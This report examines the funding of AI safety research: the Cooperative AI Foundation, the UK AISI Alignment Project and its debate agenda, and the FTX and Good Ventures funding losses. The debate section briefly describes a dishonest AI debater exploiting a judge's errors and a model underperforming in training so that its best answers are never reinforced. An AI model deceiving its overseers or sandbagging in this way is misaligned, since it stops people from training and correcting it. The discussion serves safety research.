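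The foundation runs a summer school for newcomers that lasts four or five days and had about 50 participants in 2023, 46 in 2024, over 65 in 2025 and 45 in 2026. It also offers an online course that requires little prior knowledge, and it has helped fund the PIBBSS fellowship. Senior researchers meet at a yearly retreat. In 2024 the foundation spent £249,931 on events, or at most about £3,000 for each of the 84 people at that year's summer school and retreat.

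The doctoral fellowship is a much larger investment in each person. In autumn 2024, the foundation chose a first cohort of 16 fellows from 150 applicants, of whom eight received full funding and the rest received other support. For 2026 it chose 14 from 240, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026). The best-funded fellows can receive up to $40,000 a year for three years, but the foundation describes them as the top 1% of applicants, which would be only two or three people.

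At least nine of the 14 fellows were already doctoral students when the foundation announced their places. For them, the fellowship mainly provides time and a reason to keep working on cooperation. Three have supervisors the foundation had already funded, so its grants to laboratories may be starting to produce recruits. The other 11 have no such supervisor, which suggests that the foundation also reaches people beyond its own grantees.

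### Plenty of applicants, but three grants

In 2024 the foundation had trouble finding research it wanted to fund. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals. About 350 people or teams applied over four rounds, and the foundation funded three, for a total of £657,000. Two more were revising their proposals. If each application took a week to write, the applications took nearly seven years of work in total.

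The foundation had enough money to fund more proposals, so it must have thought that most were unsuitable or not good enough. It responded by describing more precisely what it wanted, asking only the best applicants for full proposals, and adding grants for people early in their careers. A broad call for work on cooperation can attract almost anyone who studies agents, negotiation or groups. ARIA had avoided some of this difficulty by writing its questions in the language of the mathematicians it hoped to recruit.

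The foundation largely funded research before training, with research grants from 2021, a summer school from 2023 and doctoral fellowships after that. A shortage of good proposals is a reason to fund training first, but newcomers also need supervisors, and the early grants helped two laboratories that could provide them.

### What a large commitment makes possible

Unlike PIBBSS, which rarely had a full year of funding, the Cooperative AI Foundation could offer a doctoral student three years of support and give Conitzer's laboratory a grant from 2021 to 2025. The foundation says it aims for improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer, a goal that would be less credible if it still had to raise money for next year's salaries.

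The commitment may also have helped attract well-known trustees. The five founding trustees were Dafoe (now at Google DeepMind), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Eric Horvitz (Microsoft's chief scientific officer), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Ruairi Donnelly. None received a salary for the role. A university is more likely to take a new charity seriously if people like these are on its board. But Dafoe had helped start the field, and some of the others might have joined even a much smaller foundation.

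The money also gave the foundation time to learn how to recruit at universities. It spent only about £92,000 in 2022, became a registered charity that December, and replaced its grant process at the end of 2023. A seeding programme with two years of funding would have been nearly over by then. The drawback was that few people outside the two laboratories benefited during the first 18 months.

The foundation can say much less about results. Tilli (2025) explained in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* that many funded projects had not finished and that it was too early to judge their long-term effects. In a survey, 74% of participants in the 2024 summer school said it had made them more motivated to pursue careers in the field. This is encouraging, but it measures enthusiasm just after an event rather than retention. Three years have passed since the 2023 school, so the foundation could already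 find out how many of that year's participants still work on cooperation.

### How much of the $15 million is left?

The foundation has sometimes called its money an endowment, which normally means a sum invested so that an organisation can spend the returns. But the donor pays in yearly instalments, and the foundation spends them. At a 4% return, a $15 million endowment would provide $600,000 a year, about a quarter of what the foundation spent in 2024. Spending the instalments directly pays for a much larger programme, but only for a few years.

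From 2022 to 2024 the foundation received £6.73 million in donations, or roughly $8.4 million. If all of it came from the original $15 million commitment, at most $6.6 million was still due at the start of 2025. The commitment may also have covered some grants in 2021, which would leave less.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* records $3 million from Macroscopic Ventures as part of a four-year commitment of $11.4 million, but doesn't explain how that relates to the $15 million. If the four years began in 2022, about $3 million remained for 2025. If they began in 2023, about $6 million remained for 2025 and 2026. Either way, the commitment probably expires by the end of 2026 unless Macroscopic has renewed it.

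The foundation also had £2.72 million in reserves at the end of 2024, enough for about 19 months at that year's spending rate. It kept the money in accounts that paid no interest. At 4%, the cash it held at the start of the year would have earned about £144,000, roughly half of what it recorded for doctoral fellowships.

### One donor, with a seat on the board

The foundation depends on a single funder. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), Polaris Ventures, as Macroscopic was then called, gave £1,948,409 that year, which was all of the foundation's donations and 99% of its income. The $3 million instalment for 2024 also appears to account for all donations that year, when other income was only £8,165.

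Macroscopic could easily afford to keep funding the foundation. It gave about $30 million in grants in 2025, according to EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, and cooperative AI is still among its stated interests. It also bought shares in Anthropic in two early funding rounds, so its wealth may depend partly on how well AI companies do. The greater risk for the foundation is probably that Macroscopic comes to prefer another way of supporting the field, or another cause.

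Jesse Clifton, a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic, joined the foundation's board in June 2025, on the day Donnelly left. His presence on the board should give the foundation early warning if the donor's plans change. It also makes it harder for the foundation to develop aims that the donor doesn't share.

The trustees have recognised the problem. Their 2026 advertisement for the foundation's first chief executive, *Chief Executive Officer* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), listed "building a diversified funding base" among the duties. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would start in October 2026. If the donor has not renewed its commitment, she may have very little time to find other income.

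### Other funders arrive

The best sign of wider support came in June 2026, when the foundation, Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and ARIA offered up to $10 million for research on the risks of many interacting agents. Google's charitable arm also supported the call. A single award can be worth $1 million, twice the largest grant on the foundation's lists, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026). The announcement does not give each partner's share, so it is unclear how much of the money is new to the field or whether any will pay for the foundation's staff and training.

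Smaller projects have also found other donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund helped pay for a cooperative AI fellowship in Cape Town, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* (2026).

Some university researchers work on the subject without the foundation's grants. The recap of the 2026 summer school lists six guest speakers, from universities in Toronto, Jerusalem and Singapore as well as Redwood Research and Google DeepMind. None appears among the foundation's listed grant recipients up to July 2025, though some may have worked in laboratories it funded.

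No one seems to have published a count of papers on cooperative AI by year. Such a count would need care, because a researcher who has studied bargaining for 20 years can add "cooperative AI" to a title without changing anything else. A better measure would be the number of authors whose earlier papers were on other topics. Researchers could compare those authors with the foundation's lists of grantees, fellows and summer school participants.

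There may still be few specialists. Arb Research estimated in 2025 that about ten full-time staff worked on theory for aligning multiple AIs, while the foundation's four summer schools have had about 200 places. Arb Research's category is narrower than cooperative AI, but the difference suggests that most participants either work on other parts of the subject or combine it with other work.

### The foundation, or the rise of AI agents?

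In 2021, the idea that millions of AI agents would negotiate for different owners was mostly a prediction. Companies now sell agents that act for their customers, so researchers and funders have a reason to study them apart from the foundation's work. The foundation wrote in its advertisement for a chief executive that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected. Doctoral applications rose from 150 to 240 during the same period, and the spread of agents could explain all of that increase.

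Google DeepMind's interest is also poor evidence of the foundation's influence. The joint call lists three papers that inspired it, and the first is Google DeepMind's own *Distributional AGI Safety*, according to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences* (2026). Google DeepMind employs two of the foundation's trustees and several of its advisers, some of whom worked on multi-agent systems before the foundation existed. The foundation may have persuaded the company to spend more, or the company's researchers may have shaped the foundation.

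The foundation has a stronger claim to credit for the people it supported before agents became popular. Its grants to the laboratories at Oxford and Carnegie Mellon date from 2021, and by 2026 Foerster was supervising two of the foundation's new doctoral fellows. The early money may have mattered most because it meant some researchers were ready when demand for their work grew, as with CIFAR's support for neural networks. But Foerster and Conitzer were already established and might have found other money for much of the same work.

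Companies will also have more reason to fund some parts of the agenda than others. The June call covers test environments, the behaviour of large networks, ways to establish an agent's identity and reputation, and oversight. Companies need most of these before customers will trust their agents. But a company that sells an agent to the haulier has little reason to make it settle for £500 when it could get £800. If the donor left, research on this bargaining problem would probably be harder to fund than research on how networks of agents fail.

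## The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend, and to attract specialists from other fields. The fund has 16 backers, whereas the Cooperative AI Foundation gets almost all its money from one donor. In June 2026, several of the people who ran the project left to found Resolution. By August 2026, AISI no longer expected to hold the second round of grants it had promised for that summer.

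### Who put in the money

The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, which made £27 million. The fund's former leaders call it a £30 million fund, perhaps because they round up. The announcements describe these contributions from partners:

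| Partner | Contribution |
| --- | --- |
| OpenAI | £5.6 million |
| Amazon Web Services | up to £5 million in cloud computing credits |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute and CIFAR | $1 million, for four Canadian projects |
| Anthropic | computing resources of unstated value |

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives the figure for OpenAI, which is nearly half of the money added in February and about a fifth of the total. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, reports that each Canadian project can receive up to $165,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars. At that rate the $1 million would last about 18 months. It isn't clear whether Amazon's credits count towards the original £15 million. If they do, up to a third of that sum was of little use to someone who works on proofs.

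The other backers include Microsoft, Schmidt Sciences, ARIA and Australia's AI safety institute. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could score applications by its own criteria, so the fund worked partly as a shared application system for several grantmakers. This saves researchers a lot of paperwork, and if one company left, the projects paid for by the other backers could probably continue.

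City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* raised the question of whether a fund that relies so heavily on companies can be independent. OpenAI's Mia Glaese said at the February announcement that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions. A proof that OpenAI's training methods can't work would be awkward for the company no matter who funded it, but a company that scores applications can avoid funding the search for such a proof.

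### Questions written for specialists

Before the fund opened, UK AISI described how it planned to recruit people. Its researchers would take a promising approach to alignment and sketch a safety case, the full argument a developer would need to show that a system is safe. They would use the sketch to find the steps that nobody could yet support. AISI expected that it could state many of these gaps as problems in existing fields, and then pay experts in those fields to work on them. It thought the problems already available could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment.

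One such approach is debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge and training rewards the winner. Its safety case needs four claims:

- The systems have learned to play the game well.
- The game rewards correct answers when the systems play it well.
- They will behave in much the same way once people start using them.
- It is safe enough for their answers to be correct most of the time.

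The second claim is partly a matter for complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory different problems require. The first depends more on learning theory. UK AISI also had a question for researchers who study bounded rationality (the limits on how well a player can reason): would modelling these limits differently change how the debaters behave?

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* arranges its questions by discipline and advises readers to go straight to their own field. ARIA had recruited category theorists in a similar way, but AISI applied the method to many more subjects. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, written by an early reader, describes the agenda as surprisingly theoretical and broad.

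AISI also looked for recruits in existing online communities. *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (Irving, 2025), posted on a discussion site for users of the proof language Lean, invited people to request a place at a three-day meeting in London that October. Irving wanted more experts in complexity theory and other kinds of theory to work on safety, including some who had never done so, and the first person to reply asked, "Why complexity theory?"

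### Debate as an interactive proof

In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. The verifier can't solve the problem alone, but it can ask questions that a dishonest prover will eventually fail to answer. Debate adds a second powerful player, who tries to expose the first one's false claims.

Suppose an AI system claims that the million entries in a company's ledger add up to £80 million. The judge is a person with time to look up only one entry. The AI, acting as the prover, divides the ledger into ten blocks and gives a subtotal for each, and the judge checks that the subtotals add up to £80 million. A second AI, the opponent, names a subtotal that it says is wrong. The prover then divides that block into ten, and so on. After six rounds the two AIs are arguing about a single entry, and the judge looks it up.

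If the total is false but the subtotals add up to it, at least one subtotal must be false. An honest opponent can therefore name a false subtotal at each stage, until the prover has to defend a false entry. If the total is true, an honest prover can give true subtotals at every stage, so the opponent has no error to expose. The judge does six short sums and looks up one entry. The judge gets the right answer as long as one of the two systems is honest and can do the arithmetic.

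The same idea works for much harder questions. With ideal players, a judge with limited time can settle any question that a computer with limited memory could settle in unlimited time. (Here, "limited" means that the time or memory grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length.) A single prover can achieve this too if the question is purely mathematical. But the known method uses algebra that fails when the judge has to consult human opinions, which is one reason to have two systems compete.

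The ledger is an easy case because the opponent can redo the sums. In other debates, a dishonest prover can quickly produce an argument that an honest opponent would need exponentially long to refute. For example, an argument might have a million steps, one of them wrong. The opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't tell where the mistake is. If it has to guess which of ten parts contains the mistake in each of six rounds, it will find the mistake one time in a million. The judge can't reject every long argument the opponent disputes, because some of them are correct.

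AISI's researchers have worked on a version called prover-estimator debate to deal with this. The second player estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of having to find the mistake, and the prover decides which part to examine next. However, the proof that a suitable estimator exists uses an algorithm that takes exponential time. One of the problems in UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is to prove that exponential time is unavoidable or find a counterexample. A complexity theorist can attempt it without knowing how to train a neural network, and publish the answer in an ordinary theory journal.

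### Where the method can go wrong

Human judges make mistakes, and a debater can exploit them. Suppose the judge misreads 1% of the ledger's entries. If each debate ended at a random entry, the judge would misread it about 1% of the time. But a dishonest opponent who knows which entries those are can steer every debate to one of them, so an honest prover always loses.

UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* covers how to design human supervision to reduce such errors. AISI also wants theorists to find a form of debate that reports uncertainty whenever a small share of wrong human answers could change the result. A commenter on AISI's agenda doubted that anyone could define systematic error precisely enough for this, because almost every error is systematic in a sufficiently detailed model. The commenter did not expect debate to work, but thought many of the smaller problems would be worth solving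 anyway.

The systems may also fail to learn the game. During training, a model could avoid giving its best answers so that training never reinforces them. Researchers cannot use a theorem about ideal players to predict whether this will happen.

A specialist can therefore solve the stated problem and still contribute little to safety, because the problem's assumptions don't hold for real models. This risk comes with letting people work on one piece without learning the whole argument, so whoever chooses the questions has a lot of responsibility.

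### The first 60 projects

*Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in eight countries. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000 if the whole £27 million went to these projects. About 7.5% of applicants succeeded, compared with fewer than 1% of applicants to the Cooperative AI Foundation in 2024. AISI's more precise questions may partly explain the higher rate, but AISI and its partners also had far more to spend.

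Each shortlisted applicant was to spend about four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, an expert assigned by AISI who had no vote on the final decision. The sponsor's help is especially useful to newcomers, who know their own subject but may not know which version of a question matters for alignment.

Several grants went to people known mainly for work in other subjects, though AISI does not say how many of the grantees were new to alignment:

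- The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT study how rules and information affect people's choices. They are applying this to AI systems, which designers can build to forget things. An employer can't make a member of staff forget a secret, so economists have had little reason to study this option.
- Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist, and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers could better predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach, and perhaps steer it away from unsafe ones.
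- John Duchi, Ramesh Johari and Benjamin Van Roy, also at Stanford, are studying what data AI agents need to reflect people's honest preferences. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* adds that Van Roy has another grant, for a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerous system.

Some of the money went to established safety researchers. LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, received a grant to develop an AI system that is easier to inspect. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board. AISI planned to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage, and advisers did not necessarily choose the grants. Still, the overlap shows how few senior people the field has.

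The projects are less than a year old, and many may run for two years, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results.

### Rules that suit people with secure jobs

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended project lengths of four to six months for projects AISI funded itself, and six to 24 months for the fund as a whole. The fund covered all eligible costs but normally paid monthly in arrears, once researchers had reported on their milestones.

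A professor can easily wait for the grant money, because the university pays the salaries until it arrives. The terms were harder on early-career researchers. The fund would not pay for a full doctorate or for training, and the lead applicant needed an employment contract for the whole project. The agreement also ended if a researcher moved to another university, which they often have to do at that stage.

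So the fund could bring in experts quickly, but unlike the Cooperative AI Foundation's doctoral fellowships, it was not designed to train new researchers.

### When the leaders leave

Geoffrey Irving left for Resolution with Jacob Pfau of AISI's Alignment Team and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. Others from the team went with them. They did not name anyone to take over the fund when they announced the move in June 2026, four months after AISI announced the first grants.

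Their departure did not cancel any grants, because the contracts are between the funders and the researchers' institutions. The published questions are still available. The more immediate loss is probably expert advice, because AISI expected grantees to have monthly calls with their sponsors, and its Alignment Team was to support them throughout. Replacements will be hard to find in the most specialised areas, such as asymptotic guarantees, which have very few full-time researchers.

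Losing its leaders may also have made a second round less likely. In February, AISI and the government both said that it would open in the summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI still expected to offer other academic grants. The first round had used over £27 million, apparently everything the backers had promised, so AISI would have needed new money even if its leaders had stayed. Raising it would have been harder without the people who had persuaded the first backers and could tell them what the research was achieving.

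AISI still listed all 16 backers in August, so none seems to have withdrawn. This is only weak evidence of continued support, because a backer whose money has already gone to grantees has little left to withdraw.

The agenda may have lost much less than the fund did, because Irving and his colleagues left to do more of the work. MIRI's leaders, by contrast, closed their team because they no longer believed in the work. Resolution might hire some of the fund's grantees or pay for their next projects. Those researchers would then depend on Coefficient Giving, which funds Resolution, rather than on a coalition.

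### Many funders, one team

Having 16 backers protects researchers from the loss of any one of them, but the backers are not fully independent of each other. AISI, ARIA and UK Research and Innovation all get their money from the British government. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon might all cut their spending in the same downturn. The other backers also relied on AISI to write the questions, advise applicants and run the selection, so the fund was much more vulnerable to losing AISI's expertise than to losing one backer's money.

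The Alignment Project also gave its grantees fewer reasons to become a community than ARIA's theorists had, who met quarterly and worked on a joint product. Under its rules, grantees' main regular contact is with the sponsor, so a grantee could finish a project without getting to know any of the others. An economist and a complexity theorist are also unlikely to meet at conferences in their own fields.

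In two or three years, AISI could measure retention by counting how many grantees are still publishing on alignment. Like PIBBSS, it has a ready comparison group in the people it nearly chose. The 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get grants also had the chance to work on their proposals with a sponsor, and AISI could count how many of them are still publishing on alignment too.

Retaining researchers may matter less here than in the other programmes. If a complexity theorist settles the question about the estimator and then returns to other work, others can still use the theorem. But an answer usually raises further questions, and only someone who understands the whole safety case can tell which are worth funding. Many of the people who could do that at AISI have since moved to Resolution.

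## Sudden losses of funding: the FTX Future Fund and Good Ventures' withdrawals

The Alignment Project's grantees kept their contracts when its leaders left, but the FTX Future Fund collapsed in November 2022 before paying many of the grants it had promised. Lawyers then asked some recipients to return money they had already spent. In 2024 Good Ventures, the main funder of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), withdrew from a handful of small areas. The cut was minor for Good Ventures, but some groups working in those areas lost one of their largest funders.

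### What FTX had promised

The Future Fund was a charitable arm of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange. It launched in February 2022 and planned to give away at least $100 million, and possibly $1 billion, in its first year. By 1 September it had awarded $160 million, according to Fortune (2022).

The $160 million covered many causes, including $10 million for HelixNano, a biotechnology start-up. AI safety's share is harder to establish, but FTX gave $1.25 million to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's research organisation. Cointelegraph's *FTX probes $6.5M in payments to AI safety group amid clawback crusade* reports that FTX's bankruptcy estate later looked into $6.5 million that had gone to the Center for AI Safety. These two sums equal about 5% of the total, but they leave out every smaller grant in the field.

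Lightcone Infrastructure was one of the organisations most exposed to FTX's collapse, because FTX was one of its three main funders. Lightcone runs LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where many alignment researchers publish. A fast-growing funder can lead organisations to take on commitments that outlast it, and FTX encouraged Lightcone to expand aggressively. Lightcone bought a hotel for $16.5 million and spent about $6 million turning it into a campus for conferences and fellowships, although FTX never paid directly for the project.

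### Unpaid grants and emergency help

The Future Fund's team resigned on 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In an open letter, reported by Fortune (2022), they wrote that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Anyone who had left a job because of one of these grants lost the promised funding after already giving up their salary.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from FTX grantees who worked on AI risk, biosecurity or building the community concerned with humanity's long-term future. Grantees could apply if FTX had not paid them in full, or if they had the money but wanted to set it aside for FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy told the second group not to assume that it would fund them. It planned to judge all the applicants alongside its other funding opportunities. Stern explained that donors with at least $100,000 to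 give could contribute to this effort or ask Open Philanthropy to forward suitable applications.

At the same time, Open Philanthropy paused most of its own funding for long-term causes, including AI safety. It honoured existing commitments, protected its core grantees from serious disruption and still considered urgent requests, especially small ones. Most other new applications had to wait. The collapse therefore also affected newcomers who had never dealt with FTX. Young agendas depend more on newcomers than established ones do.

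Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees with career transitions, enough for about 25 people at $30,000 each. Its total help was larger, because it recorded its grants to affected organisations separately.

### Money that grantees had to return

When a company goes bankrupt, its estate can try to recover the company's earlier gifts to raise money for creditors. This is called a clawback. FTX's lawyers had a list of over 1,200 charitable donations and pursued the largest first. By 2024 they had collected about $70 million from more than 50 non-profits without suing, according to a court-appointed examiner quoted by Molly in *FTX Examiner Report*.

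The lawyers concluded that the smallest donations would cost more to recover than they were worth. But Molly, who worked with Open Philanthropy's legal team, knew of many people with grants below $50,000 who had received clawback letters. For someone living on such a grant, even legal advice could be expensive.

ARC was in a fairly easy position. Its *Funding from FTX* (2022) explained that most of the grant was unspent and that other supporters were happy to fill the gap. ARC set the money aside and by 2024 had returned it, less legal and administrative expenses. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of several effective altruism organisations, agreed to return more than $22 million. Commenters under *Habryka's Quick takes* saw good news for groups that had received FTX money through Effective Ventures, because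 the settlement described suing many of the smaller ones as uneconomical.

ARC acknowledged that the moral question was harder for organisations that had already spent the money and had poor prospects of raising more. Lightcone, one of these organisations, had run out of money by early 2023 and later returned about half of what FTX had given it. Legal fees took another 15%. Jaan Tallinn and his associates provided $1.7 million for the settlement, partly as an advance on future donations. Tallinn had no connection to FTX, but he expected to pay only half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for Lightcone until it had worked off $1.29 million of this sum.

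The threat lasted two years for most American grantees. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate had until November 2024 to file claims, unless a recipient had agreed to extend the deadline. A commenter in New Zealand pointed out that grantees abroad might face longer limits, such as that country's six years, though the estate was unlikely to pursue a small grant there.

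By then some people could not return money even if they wanted to. Aceso Under Glass' *FTX, Golden Geese, and the Widow's Mite* describes receiving $33,000 and still having about a fifth of it. The estate did not reply to an offer to return the rest, so the author planned to give it to a food charity.

### How a shortage reached small grantees

Early-career researchers often apply to the Long-Term Future Fund rather than to a large foundation. The fund made 34 grants worth $1.3 million in 2020. According to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, it received 878 applications in the year to March 2023 and made 263 grants worth $9.1 million. The average grant that year was about $35,000.

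In summer 2023 the fund needed about $1 million a month to support every project it thought deserved money, but expected to receive only $360,000. EA Funds put the shortfall at $640,000 a month, enough for about 18 average grants.

This was partly because Open Philanthropy had decided to make the fund more independent. It replaced a guaranteed contribution with a temporary match, paying $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million over six months. The expected $360,000 a month was thus about $120,000 from the public and $240,000 from Open Philanthropy. To close the gap, the fund needed another $213,000 a month from the public. Matching encourages donations, but it also made the fund more sensitive to small donors, because it lost $3,000 whenever the public gave $1,000 less.

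FTX's collapse probably made the shortage worse, because applicants had one fewer funder to apply to. But the fund's figures do not show how many of them had relied on FTX, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole shortage to the collapse.

Many applicants had just taken part in the MATS fellowship, then called SERI MATS, and wanted to continue the research they had started there. According to *LTFF and EAIF are unusually funding-constrained right now*, their applications were urgent and better than usual. Lawrence Chan, who evaluated a batch of AI safety applications, wanted to fund a third to a half of them, but the fund was on track to support a much smaller share. A funding shortage at this point is particularly wasteful because someone has already paid to recruit and train the applicants.

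According to Zhang in *Long-Term Future Fund*, the fund wanted $6.2 million for the next six months, including the match. By 21 December 2023 donors had given enough to use up the match, which implies a total of at least $5.25 million, most of the target. The money may still have come too late for a researcher who needed an answer in September.

### The areas Good Ventures left

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. A commenter later estimated that it gave about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, which would put the cut at less than $30 million a year.

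Good Ventures did not list the areas. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, named only research on digital minds when he announced the change. The rest of this list comes from commenters, affected groups and later statements, so it may be incomplete.

| Area | Evidence that Good Ventures left or limited it | What happened next |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digital minds | Berger invited other donors to take over | Good Ventures reopened the area in October 2025 |
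| Invertebrate and wild animal welfare | Commenters and an affected organisation, Rethink Priorities | Another funder supported some of the insect work |
| Gene editing | One commenter, who was unsure about human uses | Unclear |
| Building the rationality community around LessWrong | Lightcone could no longer receive its money | Lightcone turned to individual donors and income from its campus |
| Some right-of-centre AI policy work | An Open Philanthropy grantmaker confirmed it | Other funders supported some work; Good Ventures widened its range in October 2025 |
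| Some research on humanity's long-term strategy | Open Philanthropy mentioned it when announcing the 2025 change | Good Ventures considers it case by case |

### Why it withdrew

Good Ventures said that rapid growth had "stretched us too thin" and that its leaders wanted to concentrate on areas they believed in more strongly. It stressed that Open Philanthropy's staff had not made the decision to withdraw funding, and that the decision was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

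Dustin Moskovitz gave a fuller account in the comments under Berger's *An update from Good Ventures* (2024). He felt responsible for whatever he funded, and each new area took up time, energy and political influence, which he had less of than money. He generally thought the abandoned areas were valuable. But he worried that research on digital minds would encourage people to think AI safety was about conscious machines turning on humans, as in the Terminator films, and he wanted somebody else to fund that research.

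The collapse of FTX also contributed to Moskovitz's decision by making him less willing to support everything. He had hoped that FTX would be the first of several new large donors. After it collapsed he was again the field's dominant funder, and he thought the wider movement was becoming less attractive to other donors.

Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, thought Good Ventures was excluding particular methods and associations rather than narrowing its priorities. Good Ventures still supported AI safety, but Lightcone could not receive a grant for its work in that area. Moskovitz replied that he needed broad rules because he couldn't assess every grantee. He wrote of the rationality community, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if funding it might do good.

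Habryka also argued that unusual subjects had attracted other major donors, including Tallinn, and that dropping those subjects would make the field poorer. Moskovitz doubted this, and the evidence they had could not settle the question. But their exchange shows why good results may not protect an unpopular agenda. Unlike MIRI's leaders, Moskovitz withdrew from work he still expected to be useful.

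### Notice and exit grants

Good Ventures told the immediately affected grantees before announcing the change publicly. Berger apologised to them for the unwelcome surprise and for Open Philanthropy not anticipating it better. The announcement does not give a timetable or mention exit grants, final payments that give a grantee time to find other income or close a project. A commenter argued that the dominant funder in a small area should leave slowly, because everyone it drops will be looking for replacement money at once.

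Open Philanthropy had given Lightcone an exit grant the year before. *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support (2023)* (2023) records $2.59 million for LessWrong and exploratory work on new projects, and $370,000 as an exit grant for Lightcone's other activities. Lightcone was then cutting its spending from about $8 million a year to $3 million. At the lower rate, $370,000 would have covered about six weeks of the whole organisation's spending, though the grant was meant for only part of it. Sloan, by contrast, had given the BioBE Center two years' notice.

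After the 2024 announcement, Lightcone could no longer count on Good Ventures to fund LessWrong either. Two of its three main funders were gone, and Tallinn was holding back half of what the third recommended. Lightcone estimated, very roughly, that it had lost access to five-sixths of its earlier funding. It appealed to the public for money and rented out its campus. The rentals brought in about $1.8 million in 2024, less than running costs and interest. In a later appeal, Lightcone said it still needed about $2 million to get through the next year.

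### Who paid for research on digital minds?

Digital minds researchers study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. Their work overlaps with AI safety. For example, one commenter on the withdrawal suggested paying a misaligned AI to reveal its aims, which would require some understanding of what it wants. Another objected that the AI would reasonably suspect a trick.

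Moskovitz believed that the field needed little money at this stage, which should have made his funding easier to replace. But Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that had worked on both animals and digital minds, apparently lost a significant amount of funding for digital minds. It raised some replacement money but secured no long-term commitments. The Navigation Fund promised to sustain Rethink Priorities' insect welfare work through 2026, but not its work on digital minds.

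In October 2025, about 16 months after the announcement, Good Ventures agreed to consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds again. Open Philanthropy gave no budget and had not decided whether to invite public applications. It did not consider the change very large, because it was increasingly working with other donors and expected to find money for the best projects anyway. This was part of a wider shift. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) described that shift as a major change of direction, made as Good Ventures approached the level of spending its founders wanted.

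The donor's return is good news for researchers, but the subfield again relies partly on one that has left before. Researchers planning a career in it could be more confident if another funder had committed a known sum for several years.

In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, lukeprog, whose team at Open Philanthropy recommended AI policy grants, described a different problem in that field. He wrote that other donors had millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, available for right-of-centre projects, but that his team could not find enough good ones. A commenter replied that Good Ventures' reluctance discouraged people from starting such projects. Both could be right, since founders have less reason to develop a proposal if they think the largest funder will refuse it.

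### The two losses compared

| | FTX Future Fund, 2022 | Good Ventures, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning | Almost none | Private notice before the announcement; length not stated |
| Size | The entire fund, which had awarded $160m by September | Less than 5% of yearly giving |
| Money already paid | The estate could try to reclaim it | No known attempt to reclaim it |
| Replacement | Emergency applications to Open Philanthropy, while it paused most similar grants | Searches for other donors; Good Ventures partly returned in 2025 |

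The FTX grantees all needed money at the same time, and many had to ask the same remaining funder, but that funder often already supported their subjects. The groups that lost Good Ventures' money in 2024 had to find someone willing to support their particular subject, even though AI safety as a whole still had a large funder. A good researcher on a popular agenda might therefore recover more easily from a collapse like FTX's than a researcher on digital minds would from a much smaller withdrawal.

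### Did researchers leave?

The money is easier to trace than the people. Open Philanthropy's career transition grants show that some FTX grantees needed to change their plans, but how many there were and where they went cannot be determined from the total. Some may have used the money to find another job in AI safety. Lightcone's smaller budget is no better a measure, because its earlier spending included building work.

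Most of the first-hand accounts come from organisations that survived or from grantees deciding whether to return money, and they contain little about researchers who changed topic. Open Philanthropy surveyed people in 2020 and 2023 about what had helped their careers, but it chose people who were already doing work it valued, so someone who had left the field after losing a grant would probably not have received the survey.

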